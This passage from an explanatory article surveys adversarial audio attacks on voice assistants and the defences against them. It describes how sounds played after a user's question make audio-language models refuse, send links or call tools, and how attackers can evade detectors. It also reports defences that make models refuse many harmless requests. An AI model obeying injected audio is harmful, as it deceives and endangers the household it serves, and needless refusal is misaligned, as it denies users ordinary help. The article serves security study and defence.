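| Adopt a different persona | 53 | 71 | 55 |
| Misuse a tool | 58 | 65 | 41 |

The first two agents are closely related to open models that the researchers used to prepare the sounds. For Voxtral-Small, they reused the sounds prepared on the open Voxtral-Mini. The two Mistral models share an audio encoder, but Voxtral-Small's language model is about eight times as large. The success rate fell for every behaviour, most sharply for the malicious link, which the model has to reproduce exactly. A household speaker whose model has no close open relative should be even harder to attack.

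The percentages overstate how often a newly made sound would work, because the researchers used only trials that had already succeeded on the open model. If 90 per cent of sounds work on the open model and 65 per cent of those also work on the commercial agent, about 59 per cent of all sounds work on both.

The tool tests also used a simpler setup than a real assistant. The researchers gave the agents the same tool definitions they had used on their own computers, and used placeholder web and email addresses. The tests show that a sound can make a commercial model ask for a file or an email that the user didn't request, but not whether a finished product would carry out that request with a real person's account.

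A confirmation step would make the attack less likely to succeed. In the two-step calendar and email test on the open models, the attack succeeded 95 per cent of the time on Ultravox, 83 per cent on Phi-4-Multimodal and 59 per cent on Voxtral-Mini. The researchers attribute the lowest figure to the fact that Voxtral-Mini tends to ask for permission before sending the email. In a kitchen, that question would alert the user, who could say no.

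The timed sound may also be too short for this kind of harm. On Voxtral-Mini, *AudioHijack* succeeded at least 75 per cent of the time with a ten-second recording and at least 63 per cent with a 7.5-second one. Shortening the recording reduced success more for tool misuse and malicious links than for the other behaviours. The sounds in *AUDIOJAILBREAK* lasted five seconds at most, and the researchers used them to force spoken replies, not to operate tools. A five-second sound might still trigger a tool, because the two groups prepared their sounds differently, but success at forcing a refusal is weak evidence that it would.

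Chen, Wang and colleagues reported the flaws to Microsoft and Mistral. According to Futurism, Mistral didn't respond when the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* asked for comment. In a reply reprinted by Futurism, Microsoft said that the study tested the model through controlled, direct interactions, whereas in practice developers build models into applications and can add further protections with the company's tools and guidance.

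This describes the experiment fairly, and the researchers list the lack of tests on integrated platforms and devices among its limitations. But the reply doesn't show that the extra layers would stop the attack. It also leaves much of the work to developers, and a household can't tell whether the developer of its assistant did that work.

### Locks, voices and confirmations

Makers of smart locks and speakers have worried for years that a stray voice could trigger a command. Tedee's *Why does a smart lock need a PIN in Google Home?* gives the example of a caller who leaves a command to unlock the front door on an answering machine in an empty house. The machine plays the message aloud, a smart speaker next to it picks up the command, and the door opens. For this reason, Google Assistant required a PIN of four to ten digits to unlock a door. Homey's *Enable PIN Protected Devices for Google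 Assistant* describes the same protection for alarms and garage doors.

Gemini has made voice unlocking less available. The lock maker Nuki says Google Home doesn't currently support locking or unlocking its product by voice, because of the switch to Gemini and a limitation on actions that require a PIN. In *Gemini can't control devices that require a PIN*, a thread on Google's forum, ElPell worries that drivers will no longer be able to open the garage by voice once Gemini arrives in cars. Another user wants to use the feature while riding a motorcycle.

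While this limitation lasts, Gemini should be unable to unlock such a door even if an attacker's sound makes it try. If Google brings back voice unlocking with a PIN, the attacker would have to include the right digits in a sound prepared beforehand, and a guess at a four-digit PIN has a one in 10,000 chance of being right. But a PIN said aloud protects less against this attacker than against most burglars, because this attacker already has a microphone in the room that could pick it up.

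Voice recognition offers a different kind of protection. Google's version, Voice Match, identifies who is speaking so that the assistant can use that person's calendar and music, but it doesn't block other people. According to Google's *Set up and manage Voice Match for your home or devices*, guests can still ask for songs, which play from the account of the first person who set up the feature. But in homes with the most expensive subscription and compatible cameras, where people can ask the assistant what the cameras recorded, whoever manages the household can limit these questions to people whose voices it recognises.

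A suffix attack might bypass such a limit, because the recording starts with the real user's voice. If the software identifies the speaker from the wake phrase or the first few words, it will correctly recognise the user and may then treat everything that follows as the user's speech. Software that checked the whole recording might notice that the last second came from somewhere else. Neither group of researchers tested this.

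Asking the user to confirm an action helps only if she knows what she is agreeing to. IT之家's *谷歌Gemini语音助理曝漏洞，黑客利用通知信息为AI“下毒* (2026) reports that the security company SafeBreach used text notifications, not sound, to make Gemini treat a user's spoken "yes" as consent to something she hadn't heard. Google has since mitigated the flaw.

### Why not simply speak a command?

An attacker with a loudspeaker near the assistant could play a recording of someone saying the wake word and a request. For many purposes this is better than adversarial audio, because ordinary speech remains easy to recognize after crossing a room, works on both cascaded and end-to-end assistants, and takes no computing to prepare. It also doesn't depend on a user asking a question first, so an attacker could use it to turn off the lights or play loud music at three in the morning, when nobody is talking to the assistant.

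Attacks that give commands by sound are also older than audio-language models. The University of Texas at San Antonio describes a study, NUIT, in which researchers took control of the voice interfaces of popular products. The malicious audio could be part of a YouTube video, so the attacker didn't need to place any equipment in the victim's home. One of the researchers said the defence was simple, but that they had to discover the attack before they could find the defence. More recently, the volunteer trials by Liu and colleagues showed that a hidden command played over a user's speech can operate a commercial AI phone.

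An even simpler way to give the user a bad answer would be to play an insult from the attacker's loudspeaker in a voice like the assistant's. This would need no access to a model and would work every time.

The timed sound has three possible advantages over these methods. The user has already opened a session, so the sound needs no wake word, which she might hear or the speaker's detector might reject. If the assistant identifies people by the start of a request, the sound may also gain the user's permissions, which a stranger's recorded voice would not. Finally, the assistant itself replies, in place of the answer she was waiting for, and she may find that more believable than a voice from elsewhere in the room. If she checks the assistant's history, she should find the reply there.

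Continued Conversation weakens the first advantage. While the microphone stays open for a follow-up, an attacker can speak an ordinary command without the wake phrase, if the assistant's filter for background speech lets it through. The computed sound keeps its main advantage only when the attacker wants to replace the answer to the user's own question. This narrow aim is more useful for harassment or discrediting a product than for theft.

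### Demonstrations and real attacks

Press coverage has sometimes blurred the difference between a laboratory result and an attack on someone's home. Futurism's article on *AudioHijack* opens with criminals using a smart speaker or phone to reach a victim's photos and bank accounts, although the experiments didn't involve a speaker or a bank account.

The OECD's monitor of AI incidents and hazards has an entry on *AudioHijack*, titled *Researchers Demonstrate Inaudible Audio Attacks That Hijack AI Voice Assistants* (2026). Its summary, which is labelled as AI-generated, includes smart speakers among the devices the attack can hijack. The researchers don't go that far, because they leave tests on real devices to future work. The entry concerns their demonstration, so it doesn't count as an attack on a household.

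Real attacks of this kind would be hard to count. If a burglar opened a door by voice, the victim would notice the theft, but someone whose assistant rudely refused to say how many stars there are would probably ask again, get the right answer, and report nothing.

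## What stops it?

Chen, Song and colleagues tried six existing defences against the weak adversary, and none of them stopped every version of the sound. Each defence warns the model, looks for dangerous content or tries to damage the computed part of the recording. A manufacturer could instead check whether the end of a recording came from the same person and place as the beginning, but neither their paper nor *AudioHijack* tested that.

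### Warnings in the model's instructions

Two of the six defences add text to the instructions the model receives with each request. Self-Reminder surrounds the request with a reminder to respond responsibly. In-Context Defense gives the model examples of harmful questions followed by refusals. The researchers tested both on Qwen2-Audio with five versions of the sound, all of which worked every time without a defence.

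ASR2 stayed at 100 per cent for two versions of the attack with either warning. For the other three, it fell to 26–53 per cent with Self-Reminder and 10–30 per cent with In-Context Defense.

The researchers blame the content of the warnings for the failures. A reminder to be responsible gives the model little reason to reject a reply with one swear word in it. The examples all concern dangerous requests, so they don't teach the model to ignore an instruction to be rude.

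A test by Chen, Wang and colleagues suggests that it wouldn't be enough for a manufacturer to write more suitable examples of injected instructions. They gave Voxtral-Mini such examples and warned it to ignore any injected instructions it received. The success rate of *AudioHijack* fell by less than 7 percentage points for most kinds of misbehaviour, and by more for refusals and malicious links. The researchers had designed the sounds to work on the model without this warning, so an attacker who knew about it might have done better.

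### Checking the reply

Llama Guard 3, a program from Meta, reads a prompt and the model's reply and labels them safe or unsafe. It flagged none of the weak adversary's attacks, but every forced reply in that test was a rude refusal, so the result is weak evidence of how the program would handle a reply that encouraged self-harm. In the strong adversary's test, which did involve dangerous content, Llama Guard 3 flagged at least 94 per cent of the harmful replies, but also at least half of the harmless ones, including some that only repeated the request.

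A filter that looks for danger is poorly suited to the woman's problem, which is that her question about the stars went unanswered. Chen, Wang and colleagues tried a more relevant check, in which the model checked whether its reply matched the user's instruction. This caught 28 per cent of attacks and wrongly flagged 4 per cent of normal replies.

The check was better at spotting openly malicious replies. It almost never caught the model refusing to help or claiming that it couldn't hear the audio, because an assistant sometimes has a good reason to say either. A refusal that swears at the user might be easier to catch than the polite ones in this test.

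### Altering the recording

An assistant can also process a recording before passing it to the model, to try to disrupt the attacker's alterations while keeping the speech clear. Chen, Song and colleagues tested three methods: AAC compression, MP3 compression and adding random noise. The weak adversary still succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time by either measure. The strong adversary's success rate fell much further, especially with added noise, but its ASR2 stayed above 20 per cent.

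One likely reason for the difference is that some of the weak adversary's recordings worked without any computed alteration. If a spoken instruction alone can change the reply, compression that keeps the user's question intelligible will probably keep the instruction intelligible too.

Chen, Wang and colleagues altered audio to detect attacks rather than prevent them. Adversarial audio often stops working after small changes, so they hid part of the audio from the model and measured how much its predictions changed. Given one attack and one clean recording, the detector would rate the attack as more suspicious 71 to 85 per cent of the time, depending on how much audio they hid. Guessing would achieve 50 per cent. When they set the detector's miss rate equal to its false alarm rate, both were between 21 and 36 per cent. Even at 21 per cent, a family that asked 50 questions a week would get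 about ten false alarms.

They also adapted WaveGuard, an older speech-recognition defence that distorts the recording instead of hiding parts of it. It scored below 60 per cent on the same scale, little better than guessing.

### Watching the model's attention

The best detector in the *AudioHijack* study was a simple classifier trained to recognise the shift of attention towards the added sound. It caught 93 per cent of attacks, and 98 per cent of its alarms were correct.

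The researchers then tested an attacker who knew about the detector and prepared sounds to avoid it. The detector caught only 69 per cent of those sounds, and 90 per cent of its alarms were correct. Trying to avoid the detector lowered the attack's success rate by no more than 10 percentage points.

False alarms would also be a bigger problem in a home than these figures suggest, because attacks there would be rare. If half the recordings in the first test were attacks, the detector raised false alarms on about 1.9 per cent of the clean ones. At that rate, a home where one request in 1,000 was an attack would get about 19 false alarms for every attack.

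Adapting the detector to a smart speaker would take more work. The detector compares the attention on two separate parts of the input, the supplied recording and the user's request. On a smart speaker, the software would first have to work out where the request ends and the attacker's sound begins.

### Dropping late sound

The simplest change is for the assistant to add nothing to a request after the endpoint, as Alexa devices do when they close the microphone. This blocks a sound that arrives after the endpoint, including one that relies on barge-in, but not one that begins during the silent wait before it. A user who remembers another detail after the endpoint has to start a new request.

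To deal with that, the assistant could cut each recording after the last frame that its detector classified as speech, before passing it to the model. In the earlier example with the 500 ms threshold, the woman's question ended at 2,300 ms and the attacker's sound began at 2,400 ms. If the detector classified the sound as noise, the software would cut the recording at about 2,300 ms and the model would never receive the sound. Trimming wouldn't make replies noticeably slower, because the assistant has to wait out the silence anyway.

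Trimming leaves in any sound that the detector classifies as speech. It could also cut off a quietly spoken last word, and it would break requests such as "What's this song?" by removing the music.

### Comparing the voice at the start and end

Software that recognises people by voice turns speech into a list of numbers that describes the speaker's voice. An assistant could use it to compare the beginning and end of each request, and ignore the end if the voice had changed. In principle, this would catch a stranger's recorded voice or a sound with no voice in it.

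The attacker's sound may be too short for a reliable comparison, since Chen, Song and colleagues succeeded with sounds lasting only half a second. The check could also fail if the sound used a recording or an imitation of the user's voice. *Your Microphone Array Retains Your Identity* (Meng, Li and colleagues, 2025) assumes that an attacker already has recordings of the victim, and notes that other researchers have fooled speaker recognition with computed sounds.

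The check would cause problems in ordinary use when two people made a request together. If a woman asked for a pizza recipe and her son added "without mushrooms", the assistant might ignore what he said.

### Noticing a change of direction

Many smart speakers have several microphones arranged in a ring. A sound reaches the nearest one first, so the software can estimate the sound's direction from small differences in arrival time. If the first part of a request came from in front of the device and the last part came from behind it, the assistant could treat the last part as suspicious.

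Meng and colleagues give the third-generation Amazon Echo as an example, with six microphones in a ring of 5 cm radius. Take two microphones on opposite sides of such a ring, 10 cm apart. The woman stands one metre from the centre, in line with both, so her voice travels 10 cm further to reach the second microphone. For a sound from another angle, the extra distance is smaller:

delay between the microphones = 0.10 m × cos(angle) ÷ 343 m/s

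The table applies this to the woman and three possible positions for the attacker's loudspeaker. The second and third rows use the angles from the room test by Chen, Song and colleagues. The last column assumes the device measures the sound 16,000 times a second. A minus sign means the sound reaches the other microphone first.

| Source | Angle | Delay (ms) | Delay in measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
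| Woman, 1 m away | 0° | 0.29 | 4.7 |
| Loudspeaker on the same side, 1 m away | 60° | 0.15 | 2.3 |
| Loudspeaker on the opposite side, 1 m away | 180° | −0.29 | −4.7 |
| Loudspeaker behind the woman, 3 m away | 0° | 0.29 | 4.7 |

When the woman stops and a loudspeaker at 60 degrees starts, the delay changes by about 2.3 measurements, compared with about 9.3 when the loudspeaker is on the opposite side. In the room test, the attack worked best with the loudspeakers on opposite sides, which is also the arrangement in which an array could most easily detect the change.

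The software could also tell a sudden change in the sound's direction from someone walking about. A person one metre from the smart speaker would have to move one metre to end up 60 degrees from where they started. Doing that in a tenth of a second would mean moving at 10 metres a second, about as fast as an Olympic sprinter.

Direction alone doesn't distinguish an attacker's loudspeaker from the user's son speaking across the table. The array also can't separate the user's voice from a loudspeaker directly behind her, as in the last row, because both sounds arrive from the same angle. Two microphones alone can't distinguish a source 60 degrees to the left from one 60 degrees to the right, but the others in the ring resolve this. Echoes are harder to handle, because a strong reflection off a tiled wall can seem to originate there.

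The woman and her son differ in both voice and direction, so combining the two checks wouldn't prevent this false alarm. A manufacturer could reduce the harm by making the response milder. If the end of a request seemed suspicious, the assistant could still answer questions but not send messages or buy anything until the user repeated the request.

### Detecting a loudspeaker

Liveness detection is meant to distinguish a person speaking in the room from a voice played through a loudspeaker. A mouth and a loudspeaker move the air differently, which leaves small differences in the recording. But the room also changes the recording, and Meng and colleagues show that moving the smart speaker to another room can make the same phrase look very different to a detector.

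Their system, ArrayID, reduces this problem by comparing the microphones in the ring. At each frequency, it measures how much the signal varies between them:

array fingerprint = standard deviation of log(signal at each microphone)

When the user moves, their distance to every microphone changes, but Meng and colleagues argue that the spread of those distances stays roughly constant because the microphones form a ring. The fingerprint should therefore depend mainly on what made the sound and much less on where the user stood.

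On its developers' own recordings, which included 14 playback devices, ArrayID was right 99.84 per cent of the time, compared with 98.81 per cent for the best earlier method. On recordings collected by another group, ArrayID scored 97.78 per cent and the best earlier method 84.37 per cent. The second comparison better indicates how ArrayID would perform in an unfamiliar home. If it wrongly rejected genuine speech at the same 2.22 per cent error rate, a family asking 50 questions a week would have about one rejected.

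Meng and colleagues designed ArrayID mainly for attacks in which a loudspeaker plays the whole command. In a suffix attack, most of the recording is the user's real voice, so ArrayID could miss the attacker's sound in the last second if it judged the whole request at once. It would need to judge short sections separately, with less sound to work with in each.

*A Continuous Liveness Detection for Voice Authentication on Smart Devices* (2021) describes a device that emits a 20 kHz tone, above most adults' hearing, and analyses the reflections while the user talks. Continuous checking suits a suffix attack better than a check at the start. The smart-speaker test had only one participant, who stood no more than a metre away. With a single microphone, accuracy fell as low as 89.55 per cent at 20 cm, so the researchers used an array for longer distances.

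The 2023 survey *Security and Privacy Problems in Voice Assistant Applications* says that methods relying only on the recording restrict how users can move and are strongly affected by the surroundings. ArrayID addresses both problems. But however accurate liveness detection becomes, an assistant that rejected all loudspeakers would also reject people who speak through an electronic speech device. Liveness detection also can't stop an attacker who is in the room and speaks to the assistant directly.

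### Asking before acting

An assistant can ask the user to confirm before it sends an email, spends money or unlocks a door. The calendar and email test in the *AudioHijack* study provides some evidence that this helps. Voxtral-Mini, the model that often asked for permission, called the tools in 63 per cent of trials, compared with 96 per cent for Ultravox and 90 per cent for Phi-4-Multimodal. Nearly all of its calls were valid, so its lower success rate came almost entirely from making fewer calls.

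In that test, the model itself decided whether to ask. Manufacturers shouldn't rely on this, because the attacker is trying to control the model's decisions. It is safer for separate software to hold every consequential action until the user approves it. That software should also write the question, so that the user hears the real recipient or price rather than a description the attacker has influenced.

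Asking the user to confirm with a spoken "yes" is weak protection if the attacker's loudspeaker can play one. Approval on a phone, or with a button on the speaker, avoids this. Confirmation adds a step each time, and people who confirm things often may stop paying attention to the question, so it makes sense to ask about a payment but not about a light switch. Confirmation also doesn't prevent a rude or false answer, since the assistant has taken no action for the user to approve.

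### Defences built for audio-language models

Since 2025, researchers have published several defences for audio-language models. Most address the strong adversary and try to restore the model's refusals, which is little help to a user who wants an answer to a harmless question.

*SPIRIT* is a partial exception, because its method is meant to undo the effect of computed noise. Djanibekov, Mukhituly and colleagues (2025) look for the units inside the model whose activity changes most when an attacker adds noise to speech, then replace their activity with what a clean version of the recording would produce.

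Attacks on Qwen2-Audio succeeded about 79 per cent of the time without the defence, but with it the model avoided a harmful reply in up to 99 per cent of cases. Replacing 5 per cent of the activity in the language model barely changed the usefulness of its answers, which scored 6.80 out of 10, compared with 6.77 without the defence. The word error rate in its transcripts of clear speech rose slightly, from 2.64 to 3.15 per cent.

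The figures for safety and usefulness come from different set-ups. The researchers measured safety using the original clean recordings, which a real assistant wouldn't have, and usefulness using clean versions estimated by noise-reduction software. Estimating them this way may work for faint noise spread over speech, but the clean version of a kitchen recording would have to leave out the attacker's sound entirely, and noise reduction might keep it. The researchers also say the defence currently triples the computing needed for each reply.

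*ALMGuard* adds a computed signal to every recording. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2025) limit this signal to frequency bands that strongly affect the model's safety behaviour but matter little for understanding speech. They report that it cut the average success rate of jailbreaks designed for audio-language models to 4.6 per cent across four models. On Qwen2-Audio, it cut the success rate of AdvWave, an attack that adds a sound after the request, to 3.1 per cent.

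AdvWave and the kitchen attack both use a suffix, but AdvWave is meant to make a model comply with a harmful request, while the kitchen attack is meant to make the assistant refuse a harmless question. Jin and colleagues computed their protective signal to make the model refuse, so it may not hinder the kitchen attack.

*AEGIS* also encourages refusal, but only when a request seems risky. Liao, Chiu and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity often distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones even when the model complied. They added a component that monitors this activity and, if the risk seems high, changes later processing to make a refusal more likely. Across six models and three collections of jailbreaks, unsafe replies fell from 17.9 to 0.4 per cent. When they left each collection out of the training and tested on it, the figure was 2.6 per cent, which is a better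 guide to how well the defence works against new attacks.

Liao and colleagues also tested other defences on Qwen2-Audio. The table gives the percentage of unsafe replies on each collection and the change in how often the model refused harmless requests.

| Defence | AJailBench | JALMBench | SACRED-Bench | Change in refusals of harmless requests (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.55 | 16.70 | 42.45 | 0 |
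| ALMGuard | 13.09 | 22.73 | 43.55 | +12.0 |
| SARSteer | 4.43 | 6.13 | 26.91 | +41.6 |
| Transcribing the audio first | 12.15 | 31.09 | 3.17 | +1.4 |
| AEGIS, trained without the collection tested | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 | +5.3 |

*ALMGuard* didn't reduce unsafe replies on any of the three collections, although its developers had reported large reductions. The retest doesn't refute their result, because it used different attacks and was run by the team behind a competing defence. But it suggests that a defence that works against one set of attacks may not work against another.

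Converting the audio to text first made the model much safer on one collection, made almost no difference on another and nearly doubled unsafe replies on the third. Switching from an end-to-end assistant to a cascaded one, which transcribes speech before responding, would therefore not prevent audio jailbreaks in general, even if transcription removed much of a computed sound.

Defences can also make a model less useful to ordinary users. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) designed *SARSteer* to make models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, because they had found that warnings in the prompt caused too many refusals. In the retest by Liao and colleagues, however, *SARSteer* increased refusals of harmless requests by 41.6 percentage points. *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (2026) calls this kind of loss of usefulness the "alignment tax".

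Feng, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested defences on ten open models in *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*. A defensive prompt reduced the average success of jailbreaks from 24.5 to 6.4 per cent, but the share of harmless requests that the models refused rose from 17.1 to 46.1 per cent. VoiceShield, a separate program that screens speech before the model receives it, reduced attack success to 16.5 per cent and raised refusals to 30.7 per cent. The harmless requests came from a safety benchmark, so the models might refuse everyday questions less often. Even so, a manufacturer that used such a prompt to stop an attacker from forcing refusals could cause more refusals than the attacker did.

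Few of these results show how well a defence works against an attacker who has studied it. Djanibekov and colleagues used attacks prepared for the undefended model, and Liao and colleagues say they didn't cover attacks aimed at *AEGIS* itself. Jin and colleagues report strong results for *ALMGuard* against attackers who had studied it. None of the three papers describes playing a sound through the air after someone else's question, which is the test a smart-speaker manufacturer would need.

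### What households can do

A household can make the attack harder to set up and limit the damage, though it can't change how its assistant processes sound. Installing updates is the best first step, because a remote intruder needs a vulnerable device near the assistant. Soundbars, Bluetooth speakers, televisions and tablets need updates as well as the smart speaker, and some accessories have to be updated through their maker's app.

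If a device no longer gets updates, the safest course is to disconnect it from the network or get rid of it, especially if it is a cheap TV box from an unknown brand. If the family wants to keep an old speaker, it also helps to move it out of the room where the assistant is.

Most smart speakers have a button that turns off the microphone. Muting stops the assistant from hearing commands that someone plays at night or while the family is out. It gives less protection against a suffix attack, because the user has to turn the microphone back on to ask a question, which is when the attacker acts. Turning off follow-up listening, such as Google's Continued Conversation, gives the attacker one less chance to add a sound and doesn't make ordinary questions harder to ask.

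The most useful limit is on what the assistant can do, because an attacker can't send email through an assistant that has no access to it. A family can disconnect email accounts, turn off voice purchasing and keep door locks out of the assistant's control, or require approval on a phone before the assistant uses any of them. A reasonable rule is to allow by voice only what the family would let a visitor do, such as controlling lights and music, but not making payments or accessing private messages.

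A single rude or irrelevant answer is much more likely to be an ordinary mistake than an attack. The user can repeat the question and check the history in the app, which may show what the assistant heard. If the odd answers continue, especially after an unfamiliar sound, she can unplug nearby devices one at a time or try the speaker in another room. If the problem stops when a particular device is off, that device may be the source. Until she finds the cause, she should check any health or money advice elsewhere.
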